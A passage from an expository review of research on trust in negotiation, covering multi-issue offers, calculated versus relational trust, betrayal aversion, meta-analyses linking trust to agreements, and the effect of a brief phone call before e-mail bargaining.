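For their first study, Yao and colleagues combined the results of 25 papers covering 1,728 pairs of negotiators. The papers recorded how often the pairs made each kind of offer and the total value of their agreements. Multi-issue offers had a correlation of 0.31 with the joint outcome, and single-issue offers had a correlation of −0.23. When researchers had counted the two kinds together, the correlation was 0.03, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed. The correlation of 0.31, which did not change after Yao and colleagues controlled for information sharing and competitive behaviour,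 means that multi-issue offers account for about a tenth of the variation in joint outcomes. Part of this correlation may arise because pairs who already see a good trade are more likely to propose one.

The second study involved 48 pairs of Chinese senior managers, who spent up to 75 minutes negotiating the sale of a cartoon series to a television station. The managers first answered seven questions about how far they trusted people in negotiations. Those who trusted less made slightly more multi-issue offers, whose share of a manager's offers fell by 6 percentage points with each extra point on the seven-point trust scale. Pairs who made more of these offers understood each other's priorities better, and this understanding accounted for their higher joint outcomes. Early multi-issue offers usually contained no useful trade, but later ones did.

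The link with understanding held only for managers who thought "holistically", meaning they paid attention to how things relate to each other and to their context. The researchers measured this by asking them which of two pictures looked more like a third. They suggest that more analytical negotiators might see the pattern if they plotted the offers.

The third study tested whether low trust causes people to make more multi-issue offers. The researchers put 138 Chinese undergraduates in 69 pairs. They told half of them that an earlier questionnaire had shown their counterpart to be honest, and the others that the results were unclear. The pairs then negotiated three issues online for 15 minutes. The share of multi-issue offers was 19 percentage points higher in the low-trust pairs. The average joint outcome was almost identical, at 4.65 with low trust and 4.66 with high trust. According to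 the researchers' analysis, trust helped the pairs in some ways but also led them to make fewer multi-issue offers, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

This is good evidence that strangers who are unsure of each other can still reach valuable agreements. It is weaker evidence that trust makes no difference, because with only 69 pairs the study could have missed a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. The low-trust students were only unsure of their counterparts. The researchers deliberately avoided calling anyone dishonest, so the result may not apply to people who expect lies. They assigned the level of trust at random but not the kind of offer, so the evidence that multi-issue offers lead to better outcomes is correlational.

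Yao and colleagues advise wary negotiators to avoid settling issues one by one, to concede slowly on what matters least to them, and to ask for packages in return. They warn that an early package may dismay a trusting counterpart who expects to exchange information first.

### What safeguards leave uncovered

Multi-issue offers help people find a good agreement but do not make anyone keep it. The students and managers in these studies never had to deliver anything, as a real supplier must. A safeguard can protect the supplier's customer only if someone can establish whether the supplier has kept her promise.

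Some promises fail that test. A consultant may promise to finish a project as fast as he can, but his client can't see how hard he is working. Sometimes the client can see that the work is poor but can't prove it to a court, as with the neglected maintenance. A negotiator's lowest acceptable price is hard to confirm even after the deal. Cramton and Dees conclude that deception is most likely in these areas, where checking is hardest.

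Safeguards can also cost more than they save. If the supplier thinks there is a 5% chance that a customer won't pay for goods that cost her $6,000, her expected loss is $300, so a $400 guarantee isn't worth buying. Asking for protection may also offend the other side and start a spiral of distrust. Cramton and Dees suggest offering the same protection in return or paying for the protection.

As Williamson accepts, contracts are always incomplete because people can't foresee everything that will happen in a long relationship. He advises choosing arrangements that help the parties adapt, and charging more or refusing the deal when the remaining hazard is too great. This is sensible, but a supplier deciding whether to build a production line for one customer must still either forgo a profitable venture or rely on the customer's good faith in situations the contract doesn't cover. James seems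 to be right that such a supplier needs trust as well as calculation.

The parties also have to rely on whoever provides the safeguard. An inspector can take a bribe, and an escrow agent can disappear with the money. Cramton and Dees reply that people would protect themselves against these third parties by the same methods, but each new check needs someone reliable to carry it out. The buyer of the machine still gains by relying on the bank instead of the seller, because she can find out far more easily how a bank has treated thousands of customers than how one seller will treat her.

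## Whether calculated and relational trust are two different things

The supplier's trust in her partner of six years may differ in kind from her trust in a customer she met last month. If so, people's answers about what the other party stands to gain or lose should vary separately from their answers about how close the two are. Relationships should also begin with calculation and add closeness later, and each form of trust should have its own effects. If all trust is instead one estimate of what the other party will do, the questions should all measure much the same thing, and people should be exactly as willing to trust a stranger as to bet on a lottery with the same odds and prizes.

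### What the questionnaires separate

Researchers usually test the first prediction with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. If nearly everyone who says that a colleague would lose by cheating also says that the colleague shares their values, one attitude could explain both answers. If many people agree with only one of the two statements, there are probably two attitudes.

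Lewicki and Stevenson asked people to answer their questions about two of four acquaintances: a co-worker they got on with, the person they trusted most, someone they dealt with professionally, and someone who had seriously broken their trust. The answers fell into three groups, matching calculus-, knowledge- and identification-based trust. Identification scored highest for the most trusted person, and calculation scored highest for the professional contact, as the relational view predicts. But the three scores were also fairly strongly correlated, which suggests that the three kinds of trust are parts of something larger.

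The calculus questions worked less well in three later studies by McAllister, Lewicki and Chaturvedi, published in 2006. Lewicki and colleagues report that these questions mostly measured fear of penalties, although in the theory people weigh benefits too. When the researchers compared the four kinds of relationship, the questions no longer formed a consistent measure, so the researchers dropped that scale. They kept the scales for knowledge and identification and added one for emotional attachment. In the last study, which followed relationships over time, these three forms of trust predicted different outcomes.

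So these studies had no working measure of calculated trust, and they provide little support for the claim that calculated and relational trust have different effects. People may still calculate, even if the questions didn't capture it. A supplier may know that her customer would lose $6,000 on every future order if he cheated, and never think of this as an attitude towards him. Questions about penalties also suit some relationships much better than others, since few people have considered what their best friend would lose by betraying them.

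Better evidence for two forms of trust comes from a different distinction, between trust based on a judgement of someone's reliability and trust based on an emotional bond. McAllister (1995) tested it in *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*. He wrote 48 statements, had eleven scholars sort them, and kept the 11 that worked best. In one statement about reliability, the respondent agrees that a colleague's track record gives no reason to doubt his competence. In one about the bond, the respondent agrees that both people would feel a sense of loss if a transfer separated them. McAllister then surveyed 194 managers and professionals about colleagues in other departments, including some they worked with well and some less well. Each set of statements was highly consistent, scoring about 0.9 out of 1, and the answers fitted a model that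 treated the two forms of trust as separate.

The reliability statements cover the colleague's competence, dedication and reputation, which are close to what Mayer and colleagues mean by ability and integrity. None of them mentions the colleague's incentives. McAllister's results therefore support a distinction between judging someone's character and being attached to them, but they don't show whether judging character differs from judging incentives.

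Two other questionnaires from the 1990s, one by Cummings and Bromiley and one by Clark and Payne, barely separated beliefs from feelings, possibly because of their wording. One of Cummings and Bromiley's statements about feeling was "We feel that we can depend on" the other party to move joint projects forward, which expresses a belief about reliability. Both questionnaires did separate what people thought of the other party from what they intended to do, such as whether they planned to check up on them.

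Gillespie's 2003 measure further divides those intentions into willingness to rely on someone's work and willingness to tell them sensitive things. This may be the most useful division for a negotiator. The buyer of the machine might be willing to rely on the seller's engineers but not to tell him about her idle production line.

### How far people trust someone they have just met

In the stage model that Lewicki later revised, trust starts at or just above zero and is based on calculation. But when Roderick Kramer surveyed MBA students in 1994, students who had never dealt with each other already reported high trust.

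In 1998, D. Harrison McKnight, Larry Cummings and Norman Chervany proposed three reasons why people trust new acquaintances. Some people are disposed to trust others in general, institutions such as courts and professional bodies offer protection if things go wrong, and people form quick impressions of strangers, for instance from the group they belong to. Only institutional protection fits easily with the idea that new acquaintances weigh costs and benefits. The buyer of the machine may trust a seller because he would lose his licence for fraud, but she may also trust him because he reminds her of an honest uncle.

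Debra Meyerson, Karl Weick and Kramer described a related case, "swift trust", in 1996. Surgical teams, airline crews and disaster rescuers have to rely on each other at once, often without having met. They can do so because each person has a defined role, has trained for it to known standards, and tries not to depart from it. They also come from a small pool of people with known reputations, and their tasks require only moderate dependence on each other. A co-pilot therefore trusts a new captain largely because she trusts how captains are trained and selected. Most negotiators can't rely on roles in this way. Two purchasing managers may share professional standards, but neither one's role obliges him to reveal his lowest price.

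People can also begin with distrust, because of the other party's reputation, an old quarrel between their groups, or a habit of expecting the worst. In 1970, Harold Kelley and Anthony Stahelski found that competitive people tend to assume others are untrustworthy, and by acting on this assumption they provoke competitive behaviour in people who would otherwise have cooperated.

Jeffries (2002), in *Subjective Norms, Dispositional Trust, and Initial Trust Development*, examined where initial trust in a negotiation comes from. He put 176 students into pairs. After a brief introduction, each student rated their trust in their partner and reported how much the people who mattered to them approved of cooperation. One then played a buyer for a chain of department stores and the other a wholesaler, and they bargained over televisions, typewriters and vacuum cleaners, usually for about half an hour.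 Afterwards they rated their trust again, along with how cooperative their partner had been.

| What the students reported | Correlation with trust before bargaining | Correlation with trust after bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| General disposition to trust people | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Approval of cooperation by people who matter to them | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Partner's cooperativeness in the bargaining | 0.35 | 0.73 |

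Disposition made no detectable difference, even after a short introduction. Social approval of cooperation was associated with higher initial trust, though it accounted for only about 7% of the variation, and the partner's conduct then became the main influence. The correlation of 0.73 between conduct and trust probably overstates the effect of conduct, because the same student rated both, one straight after the other. First impressions seem to have lasted too. Trust before the bargaining correlated at 0.54 with trust after it, and Jeffries left initial trust out of the analysis in which conduct was the only significant influence.

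Other evidence conflicts with Jeffries on disposition. A 2004 analysis of many studies by Jason Colquitt, Brent Scott and Jeffery LePine suggested that a general disposition to trust contributes to trust, along with the other party's perceived qualities and the feelings between the two. Disposition may matter mainly when people know almost nothing about each other, as Julian Rotter, who devised the questionnaire Jeffries used, had argued.

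### Trusting a person and betting on a lottery

The incentive view can explain high initial trust if strangers start with optimistic estimates. It is harder to defend if people treat a 50% chance that a person will be honest differently from a 50% chance of winning a draw.

*Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) tested this with 145 students in Boston. In its trust game, a player could take a sure $10, which also gave her partner $10, or let her partner decide the payoffs. The partner could then give each of them $15, or keep $22 and leave her with $8. Each player stated the lowest probability of having a trustworthy partner at which she would take the risk. If the actual share of trustworthy partners was at least that high, her partner's choice decided what she got. Otherwise, she received the sure $10. She had no reason to misstate her answer, since too high a figure could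 keep her out of a bet she wanted and too low a figure could commit her to one she didn't.

Other students faced the same sums, but a draw from an urn replaced the partner's decision. For some, the draw affected only their own money. For the rest, it also paid a passive second person what the partner would have received, so any concern for another person's earnings would apply here too.

| Who decides the outcome | Students stating a probability | Average probability they required |
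|---|---|---|
| Chance, affecting only the player | 25 | 0.37 |
| Chance, also paying a second person | 29 | 0.32 |
| The partner | 31 | 0.54 |

A player who cared only about average winnings would require a 2/7 (0.29) chance of winning, since she stood to gain $5 or lose $2. The players' threshold was fairly close to this when chance decided (0.32) and far above it when a person did (0.54). The threshold formula, *c*/(*b* + *c*), where *b* is the gain and *c* the loss, can be used to estimate roughly how large the loss felt. With *b* at $5, a threshold of 0.32 implies that the $2 loss felt like about $2.35, and a threshold of 0.54 implies that it felt like about $5.90. Losing $2 to a partner's choice seems to have hurt these students more than twice as much as losing it to an urn.

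Bohnet and Zeckhauser call this betrayal aversion. The buyer of the machine needed only a 25% chance that the seller would honour her candour, but she would need 40% if being misled also felt as bad as losing another 10 points. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, in *Betrayal Aversion*, later found the same general pattern in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States.

The original experiment can't show that betrayal causes the gap. Players may instead have disliked handing control to someone else or having to judge a stranger's honesty. Bohnet and Zeckhauser favour betrayal because employers in similar experiments pay to punish workers who abuse their trust, which a dislike of losing control wouldn't explain. *What you don't know won't hurt you*, a later laboratory study, notes that loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains, could also contribute.

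More seriously, other researchers found the opposite. In *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness* (2011), Fetchenhauer and Dunning gave 75 Cornell students $5 each. Each student could keep the money or hand it to an anonymous partner, who would then have $20 and could return $10 or keep everything. The students also decided whether to bet the $5 on a draw that could pay $10. The researchers told each student the true chance of getting the $10, which was the same for both decisions.

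| Chance of getting $10 | Trusted the partner | Bet on the draw |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 54% | 29% |
| 80% | 70% | 78% |

At 46% odds, students who gave up $5 got back $4.60 on average, yet most still chose to trust when a person was involved. The difference in odds had a large effect on betting and a much smaller one on trust. Trust rose from 54% to 70%, which was not statistically significant, but with so few students, that doesn't show that the odds made no difference.

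Fetchenhauer and Dunning think that both findings are real. Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked people to name the terms on which they would trust somebody, which let those people stay out of the relationship. Fetchenhauer and Dunning's students each had a particular partner and had to say yes or no, and saying no would have implied that the partner was dishonest. In another of Fetchenhauer and Dunning's experiments, more than 60% of people trusted a partner they already had, but only about 35% chose to trust when they would not be given a partner otherwise.

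Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, argue that people trust strangers largely because they feel they ought to. In one of their studies, players on average thought there was a 45% chance that their partner would return the money, but wanted a 62% chance of winning before they would make the same bet on a lottery. By the players' own figures, only 30% of them should have trusted their partner, but 64% did. Players also underestimated their partners, 79% of whom returned the money.

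The same researchers then presented one set of payoffs in two ways. In the trust game, the partner responded to the player's choice, while in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both chose at the same time. In one study, 63% of students took the risk in the trust game and 31% did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, the figures were 56% and 36%. Students expected slightly more of their partner in the trust game, but this explained only part of the gap. When the researchers pointed out that the situations were essentially the same, many students looked puzzled and leafed back through their questionnaires to check.

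Later research has not settled whether people are more or less willing to take a risk on a person than on a lottery or a machine. *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* reports two experiments, with 841 participants in all, that compared risking money on a person with risking it on a lottery at the same perceived odds. Participants took the risk more readily on a person, and neither experiment showed any sign of betrayal aversion. But in *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?* (2025), players trusted humans less than a machine even after the analysis controlled for their attitudes and beliefs, and facial-expression software recorded more anger towards the humans.

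If Fetchenhauer and Dunning are right about the cause, both results apply to negotiators, but at different moments. A supplier writing a credit policy for new customers sets her terms in advance, and may ask for more security than the risk justifies. When she meets a customer who gives his word, she may accept it at worse odds than she would take anywhere else, because refusing would insult him. A dishonest customer may therefore benefit from meeting her in person.

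Both sides in this dispute agree that the odds and the money don't fully explain trust, even between strangers who will never meet again. That counts against the view that trust is only a calculation, and equally against the view that personal feeling develops only after years of dealing. These players cared about being betrayed, or about giving offence, within minutes.

### Trusting and distrusting at the same time

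If trust and distrust are separate, as Lewicki, McAllister and Bies argued, they can combine in four ways. Casual acquaintances have little of either, close partners have much trust and little distrust, opponents have little trust and much distrust, and people who know each other well often have much of both.

Some measurements support treating trust and distrust as separate. McAllister, Lewicki and Bies took a first step towards separate scales in 2000, Gillespie found in 2003 that distrust was statistically distinct from trust, and early tests by Chongwei Wang suggested that people sort others' qualities into trust and distrust groups. But the wording of the questions can also produce separate scores. Questions about distrust are usually worded negatively, and people often answer negatively worded questions slightly differently from positive ones, whatever the subject.

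McAllister's own study of managers points the other way. He expected people who thought a colleague unreliable to keep track of the colleague's failures and prepare backup plans, and he wrote questions about these precautions. The answers were so close to the reverse of the answers about reliability that he could not separate the two sets statistically, so he left the precautions out of the rest of the study. If watchfulness is part of distrust, then distrust in this group was the same thing as low trust.

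The research is also hard to combine because scholars define distrust differently. Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki (2017), in *Revisiting the Foundations of Organizational Distrust*, found that some treat it as a belief and others as behaviour, such as monitoring or insisting on formal agreements. Under the behavioural definition, a bank that audits every customer would count as distrusting even a customer it trusts completely.

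A husband may trust his wife with the children but not with the sports car. Much of the idea's appeal comes from cases like this, but he may simply have two ordinary estimates, a high one of her childcare and a low one of her driving. Lewicki and colleagues themselves say that the right reply to "Do you trust her?" is "To do what?", and they leave open whether people combine these judgements into one.

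The harder case concerns a single matter. Suppose the supplier knows nothing about one customer, while another has kept ten promises to her and broken ten. She might put the chance that either will keep the next promise at one half, but she would feel unsure about the stranger and wary of the other man. Separate scores for trust and distrust capture this difference. So does ordinary probability. If she starts by thinking every level of reliability equally likely, her estimate after *n* promises, of which he has kept *k*, is

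(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

That gives 1/2 for the stranger and 11/22, also 1/2, for the man with the mixed record. If each now keeps a promise, her estimate rises to 2/3 for the stranger but only to 12/23, or about 0.52, for the other man. She can therefore describe each man with one estimate and the amount of evidence behind it. This leaves out the fear and suspicion that Lewicki, McAllister and Bies associate with distrust. To show that distrust is separate from trust in that sense, researchers would need to find people who are both confident and afraid about the same promise.

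### What the distinction is still good for

The evidence supports a difference between relying on someone's record and being attached to them, but not a separate, measurable attitude called calculated trust or a rule that calculation comes first. "Calculated" and "relational" are probably more useful as names for reasons to trust than for kinds of trust, and most people have several reasons at once.

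The reasons for trusting someone matter because different events weaken them. If the supplier's customer is about to retire, only his incentive to pay is weaker. If he starts delivering his forecasts late, she should think less of his competence, though he may be as fond of her as ever. If she learns that he has been mocking her to other suppliers, their bond may break while his payments remain as safe as before. A negotiator who knows which reason she is relying on will know which of these events should worry her.

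Trust based on attachment needs the closest monitoring. McAllister argued that people who believe a colleague cares about them explain away his failures, and that the feeling can outlast the evidence that produced it. A supplier who would stop a stranger's credit after two missed payments may let a friend miss five. She can keep the friendship and still limit in advance how much he may owe her.

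## Whether trust improves agreements, and what raises it at the table

A negotiator who trusts the other side gives up some protection, so she needs to know whether trust will get her a better agreement. Until 2014 the evidence was contradictory, since some experiments linked trust to better deals and others found no connection. Kong and colleagues found no published study designed to test whether trust benefits the person who trusts. They therefore carried out a meta-analysis, combining the results of earlier studies, on 38 samples of people negotiating in pairs. They left out trust games and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and counted only trust in a particular counterpart, not a general disposition to trust people.

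### Who gains when a negotiator trusts

| What the studies measured | Samples | Correlation with trust | High-trust negotiators in the upper half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrative behaviour | 14 | 0.32 | 60% |
| Distributive behaviour | 14 | −0.30 | 40% |
| Joint outcome | 20 | 0.26 | 58% |
| Trustor's own outcome | 8 | 0.10 | 53% |
| Trustor's satisfaction with the outcome | 12 | 0.48 | 66% |

The last column converts each correlation into the share of the most trusting half of negotiators who also score in the upper half on the measure in that row. If trust and the measure were unrelated, the share would be 50%. The formula, 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π for a correlation of *r*, assumes that both scores follow a bell curve.

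Trust is therefore associated with a somewhat larger combined total but almost no gain for the person who trusts. Similarly, in the sale of the machine, the buyer's candour raised the total whether or not the seller answered honestly, but it raised her own score only if he did.

Kong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the data. They estimated how strongly trust is associated with each kind of behaviour, and how strongly each behaviour is associated with the results when the other is held constant. The product of the two figures is an estimate of how much trust contributes to the results through that behaviour.

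| How trust changes behaviour | Effect on joint outcome | Effect on trustor's own outcome |
|---|---|---|
| More integrative behaviour | 0.32 × 0.11 = 0.04 | 0.32 × −0.14 = −0.04 |
| Less distributive behaviour | −0.30 × −0.20 = 0.06 | −0.30 × 0.13 = −0.04 |
| Both together | 0.10 | −0.08 |

Both changes in behaviour help the pair but put the trustor at a disadvantage. She shares information that the other side can use against her, and she stops making the extreme demands that would have won her a bigger share. But her own outcome correlates with trust at +0.10, so something else must add about 0.18 to the correlation. One possibility is that people treat a trusting counterpart better. Another is that a negotiator who gets a good deal decides afterwards that the other side was trustworthy.

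These estimates are rough. The link between distributive behaviour and the trustor's own outcome comes from two samples totalling 139 people. Kong and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of behaviour fully explain the link between trust and the joint outcome, but in their own figures the behaviours account for only 0.10 of the 0.26.

Trust correlates most strongly with satisfaction, but this correlation is the weakest evidence that trust improves agreements. Satisfaction correlated at 0.35 with a negotiator's own outcome and at only 0.06 with the joint outcome, probably because people seldom find out how much more the two sides could have gained. The buyer who believed the seller's story about overtime signed for 40 points and might well have called it a good deal.

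The kind of trust also matters. Some studies measured only belief in the other party's integrity, such as their honesty and fairness, while others measured trust in general. Belief in integrity was associated with much less distributive behaviour (−0.41, against −0.14 for general trust), while general trust was associated with more integrative behaviour (0.42, against 0.17 for integrity). Kong and colleagues suggest that a negotiator can be less guarded with anyone honest, but that working out a clever trade also takes a partner who is able and well-disposed. Both measures predicted the joint outcome about equally well.

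### Room for trades

The samples varied much more than chance would explain, partly because some negotiations contain nothing to trade. Kong and colleagues scored each negotiation by dividing the number of issues the parties could usefully trade by the total number of issues. The sale of the machine would score 1, because the parties can trade price for delivery, and a haggle over price alone would score 0.

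| Share of issues the parties can trade | Trust and integrative behaviour | Trust and joint outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Slightly more than half | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| None | 0.25 | 0.09 |

When price is the only issue, the total value of the deal can hardly vary unless the talks break down, so trust can do little to increase it. Someone buying a used car for cash may still need to trust the seller about the engine, but that trust will not increase the amount they have to divide.

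Research on simple games seems to contradict this. Balliet and Van Lange (2012), in *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation*, combined 212 results from social dilemmas, a family of games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma. They used a standard index of how far the players' interests agree:

(*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *S*).

Here *R* is what each player gets if both cooperate, *P* what each gets if both refuse, *T* what a player gets by refusing while the other cooperates, and *S* what the cooperator then gets. In the sale of the machine, where cooperating means being honest, the index is (80 − 50)/(90 − 40), or 0.6. If a liar could take 110 points and leave the honest party 10, the index would fall to 0.3. Balliet and Van Lange found that trust predicted cooperation more strongly when the index was low, that is, when the players' interests conflicted more.

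A larger gain from trading raises *R* and therefore the index, so trust should matter less. Kong and colleagues found that it mattered more, though the two findings concern different situations and outcomes. Players in a social dilemma always gain by cooperating, whereas some of the negotiations offered no such gain. Balliet and Van Lange also measured whether people cooperated, while Kong and colleagues measured how much the pair earned. Both findings could hold if trust matters most when candour can bring large gains and the other side is strongly tempted to abuse it.

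### When only one side trusts

Most studies measure how far one negotiator trusts the other. A few measure trust for the pair, after checking that the two people trust each other to a similar degree. Shared trust correlated at 0.37 with the joint outcome, compared with 0.20 for one person's trust. Kong and colleagues conclude that negotiators should build mutual trust, not only win the other side's trust.

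Shared trust correlates more strongly with joint outcomes than one party's trust does, partly because it combines the trust of two people. If each party's trust correlates with the joint outcome at 0.20, and the two parties' levels of trust correlate with each other at *ρ*, their combined trust correlates with the joint outcome at 0.40/√(2 + 2*ρ*). That is 0.28 if *ρ* is zero and less if the two parties' levels of trust tend to match. The estimate for shared trust is higher, at 0.37, but it comes from only four samples, and its margin of error runs from 0.24 to 0.50, which includes 0.28. The evidence that mutual trust matters beyond each party's own trust is therefore weaker than the difference between 0.20 and 0.37 suggests.

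Tomlinson and colleagues argued in 2009 that equal trust between two parties matters in itself. They reasoned that two people who trust each other equally see the relationship in the same way and so read each other's signals correctly. Even two people who have little trust in each other can recognise that they have to get to know each other first. If only one party trusts the other, the wary party may take an honest opening for a trick.

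They had no negotiation data of their own, but they cited suggestive findings. In a 2008 study of managers and subordinates, subordinates who trusted their manager did more helpful work beyond their duties only if the manager also trusted them. In a 2003 study of the trust game, people who sent money came out ahead only when they sent all or nearly all of it. Recipients seem to have read a small amount as distrust. This raises a problem for the advice to start with small stakes and let them grow, since a supplier may offend a stranger by offering him credit on only a $1,000 order.

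Whether matched trust matters depends on how the negotiation creates value. In the sale of the machine, each party's candour adds 30 points to the total, whatever the other does. Candour on one side therefore produces exactly half the possible gain, and unequal trust gives the pair the same total as moderate trust on both sides, though the wary party gets most of the points. Tomlinson and colleagues can be right about joint results only if one-sided candour produces less than half the gain, as it might if neither party could see the trade without information from both. Gunia, Brett and Nandkeolyar (2014) suggest otherwise in *Trust me, I'm a negotiator*, reporting that one negotiator's behaviour often swayed the whole negotiation in their studies.

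Ji (2024), in *A Dyadic Understanding of Trust in Negotiations*, tested the idea on 60 pairs of MBA students and 121 pairs of undergraduates. In the second study Ji set the level of trust on each side by experiment, and the students had to share information to discover that a deal was possible at all. Averaging the two parties' trust would hide any mismatch, so Ji fitted an equation with squared terms:

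outcome = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x* + *b*₂*y* + *b*₃*x*² + *b*₄*xy* + *b*₅*y*²,

where *x* and *y* are the two parties' trust, measured from the middle of the scale. If one party is as far above the middle as the other is below it, then *y* = −*x*, and the squared terms reduce to (*b*₃ − *b*₄ + *b*₅)*x*². If the figure in brackets is negative, the outcome curves downwards as the two move apart, although their average trust stays the same.

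In both studies, pairs did better with matched trust and worse with unequal trust. In the second, some of the effect came from differences in integrative behaviour. But Ji measured how the negotiators felt about the negotiation, not how much they earned. A trusting party misled by the other side has good reason to feel bad, even if the pair earns more in total than two silent parties would.

### Which comes first

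The evidence so far shows that trust goes with good agreements, but not that it causes them. Many of the studies asked about trust during or after the bargaining, when the negotiators already had a good idea of how it was going. Kong and colleagues compared these with laboratory studies in which the researchers measured or set the level of trust beforehand.

| What trust correlates with | Trust measured alongside | Trust measured or set beforehand |
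|---|---|---|
| Integrative behaviour | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Distributive behaviour | −0.32 | −0.14 |
| Joint outcome | 0.28 | 0.11 |

A correlation of 0.28 means that trust accounts for about 8% of the variation in joint outcomes, and 0.11 means about 1%. The most likely reason for the difference is that trust is partly a result of good bargaining. A negotiator who receives honest answers and a good package concludes that the other party is decent and reports more trust on the questionnaire.

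The figure of 0.11 may still understate how much trust helps. Trust changes during a negotiation, as it did among Jeffries's students, so a measure taken beforehand can miss trust that grew in the first ten minutes and helped in the next twenty. A measure taken afterwards includes that trust, but also picks up gratitude for a good result. Kong and colleagues are somewhat reassured that the earlier measure shows the same pattern, only weaker.

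A correlation of 0.11 is the better estimate of how much it helps to arrive at the table with more trust, and it is a small effect. It is compatible with the experiment in which Yao and colleagues found no effect of trust on joint outcomes, because an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small requires about 650 pairs, far more than they had.

### What goes with trust

Three years later, the same group, joined by Serena Lu, combined 25 samples to study what makes negotiators trust each other (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2017, *What are the determinants of interpersonal trust in dyadic negotiations?*).

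| Factor | Samples | Correlation with trust | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining face to face rather than by computer | 3 | 0.57 | 0.01 to 0.86 |
| Caring about the joint outcome more than one's own | 3 | 0.52 | 0.11 to 0.78 |
| Positive feelings | 14 | 0.39 | 0.25 to 0.51 |
| An earlier relationship, such as friendship | 7 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.51 |
| Coming from the United States rather than China or India | 4 | 0.32 | 0.02 to 0.56 |
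| Small talk | 4 | 0.26 | 0.00 to 0.49 |
| Power | 3 | 0.00 | −0.14 to 0.15 |
| Negative feelings | 9 | −0.32 | −0.40 to −0.24 |

Power, which in this research usually means having a good alternative if the talks fail, was the only factor for which Lu and colleagues found no relationship with trust. They had expected powerful negotiators to trust less, because they need the other side less and are more cynical about its kindness. But a strong alternative also limits what a negotiator can lose, which might make her more willing to take a risk, and the two effects could cancel out. With only 354 people in three samples, a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

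Only the results for feelings rest on more than seven samples. Lu and colleagues also tried to correct for studies left unpublished because their results were disappointing. The correction cut the figure for caring about the joint outcome from 0.52 to 0.22, but raised the figure for small talk from 0.26 to 0.44. Estimates that change this much are little help to a negotiator choosing between methods.

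Feelings seem to matter more for trust when negotiators have less other information. Positive feelings correlated with trust at 0.51 when people bargained by computer, but only at 0.20 when they met in person. Lu and colleagues suggest that a negotiator who can't see the other person's face relies on her own mood to judge him. If so, she has reason to doubt her judgement when she reads an offer in a very good mood.

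Nearly all these factors describe the person who trusts or the situation the two parties share. Lu and colleagues also wanted to test how the trusted party's actions affect trust, but they found too few studies to combine. They therefore had the least evidence on the question that matters most to a negotiator, how to earn the other side's trust, although negotiation books offer plenty of advice on it.

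In an experiment that Lu and colleagues cite, negotiators who faked anger lost the other side's trust and ended up at a disadvantage. In a 2002 experiment, the parties bargained over a single fixed amount, and some of them truthfully revealed their best alternative in a way the other side could check. Their opponents conceded more, and did so faster, partly because they trusted these negotiators more. Game theorists would expect the disclosure to hurt the negotiators who made it, because the other side then knows how little they would accept.

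### A phone call before the e-mails

Researchers can learn more about cause and effect by giving randomly chosen pairs something that should raise trust. In *Schmooze or Lose* (2002), Morris, Nadler and colleagues first compared bargaining by e-mail with bargaining face to face. People who used e-mail exchanged much less of the personal information that helps negotiators get to know each other. Morris and colleagues had also reported in a 2000 working paper that people using e-mail made more offers covering several issues but asked fewer clarifying questions.

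In their second experiment, half the pairs had a short, purely personal phone call before bargaining by e-mail. Those pairs felt more rapport, made more trusting plans without lowering their ambitions, and did better both economically and socially. In the 2000 version of *Schmooze or Lose*, however, the benefit appeared mainly in pairs of a man and a woman, so it may not be general.

In a larger test, Janice Nadler, one of Morris's co-authors, paired law students at Northwestern University with strangers at Duke (*Legal Negotiation and Communication Technology*, 2003). Each pair had a week to negotiate the purchase of a company car by e-mail. In 35 of the 72 pairs, the students first had to talk on the phone for five to ten minutes about anything except the deal.

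The best possible agreement was worth 30,000 points to the pair. If they failed to agree, they got 24,000, which was more than the 21,600 they would have got by splitting the difference on everything. They could therefore gain only by finding trades.

| Result | Phone call first | No phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to agree | 3 of 35 | 14 of 37 |
| Average joint score | 27,943 | 26,703 |
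| Messages that revealed priorities across issues | 17.9% | 10.2% |
| Messages that mentioned an alternative deal | 12.3% | 18.1% |
| Trust afterwards, out of 7 | 5.17 | 4.36 |

Of the 14 pairs who failed to agree without a phone call, nine had an offer on the table that would have left both people better off. None of the three pairs who failed after a phone call had such an offer. In their messages, students who had no call often took a misunderstanding as a sign of bad faith, which may explain the difference. One buyer complained of hearing nothing but assumptions and blame.

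The calls seem to have helped pairs reach agreement more than they improved the agreements. If the average scores count each failure as 24,000 points, the pairs who did agree averaged about 28,310 points with a phone call and 28,350 without one. That comparison may slightly understate the calls' effect on the quality of agreements, because the calls probably kept some difficult pairs from giving up.

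The trust ratings have the timing problem again, since the students gave them after the bargaining, and people whose talks had just collapsed would naturally rate the other side lower. A question they answered after the call and before the first e-mail gives better evidence. Students who had talked rated how cooperative they felt towards their partner at 4.77 on a scale of 1 to 7, against 3.88 for the others. So the call changed their attitude before the other side had made any offer.

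A theory based on incentives has trouble explaining this result, as Nadler points out, because a chat about the weather changes neither what a car is worth nor what anyone gains by lying. The chat isn't much evidence of character either, since dishonest people can chat just as pleasantly. The call may have made the students slower to assume the worst about an ambiguous message. In that case it would help most between strangers with no particular reason to distrust each other, communicating through a medium that makes neutral remarks look rude. Small talk may not have been necessary, since the control group had never heard their partner's voice and a brisk call about the timetable might have worked as well.

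Knowing that the other person belongs to the same group may also help. *Long and Short Routes to Success* (Moore, Kurtzberg and colleagues, 1999) reports an experiment in which students bargained by e-mail with someone from their own university or a rival one. Some pairs exchanged personal information. Talks were more likely to fail when the two came from different universities and had not exchanged personal information.

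### Five minutes on shared goals

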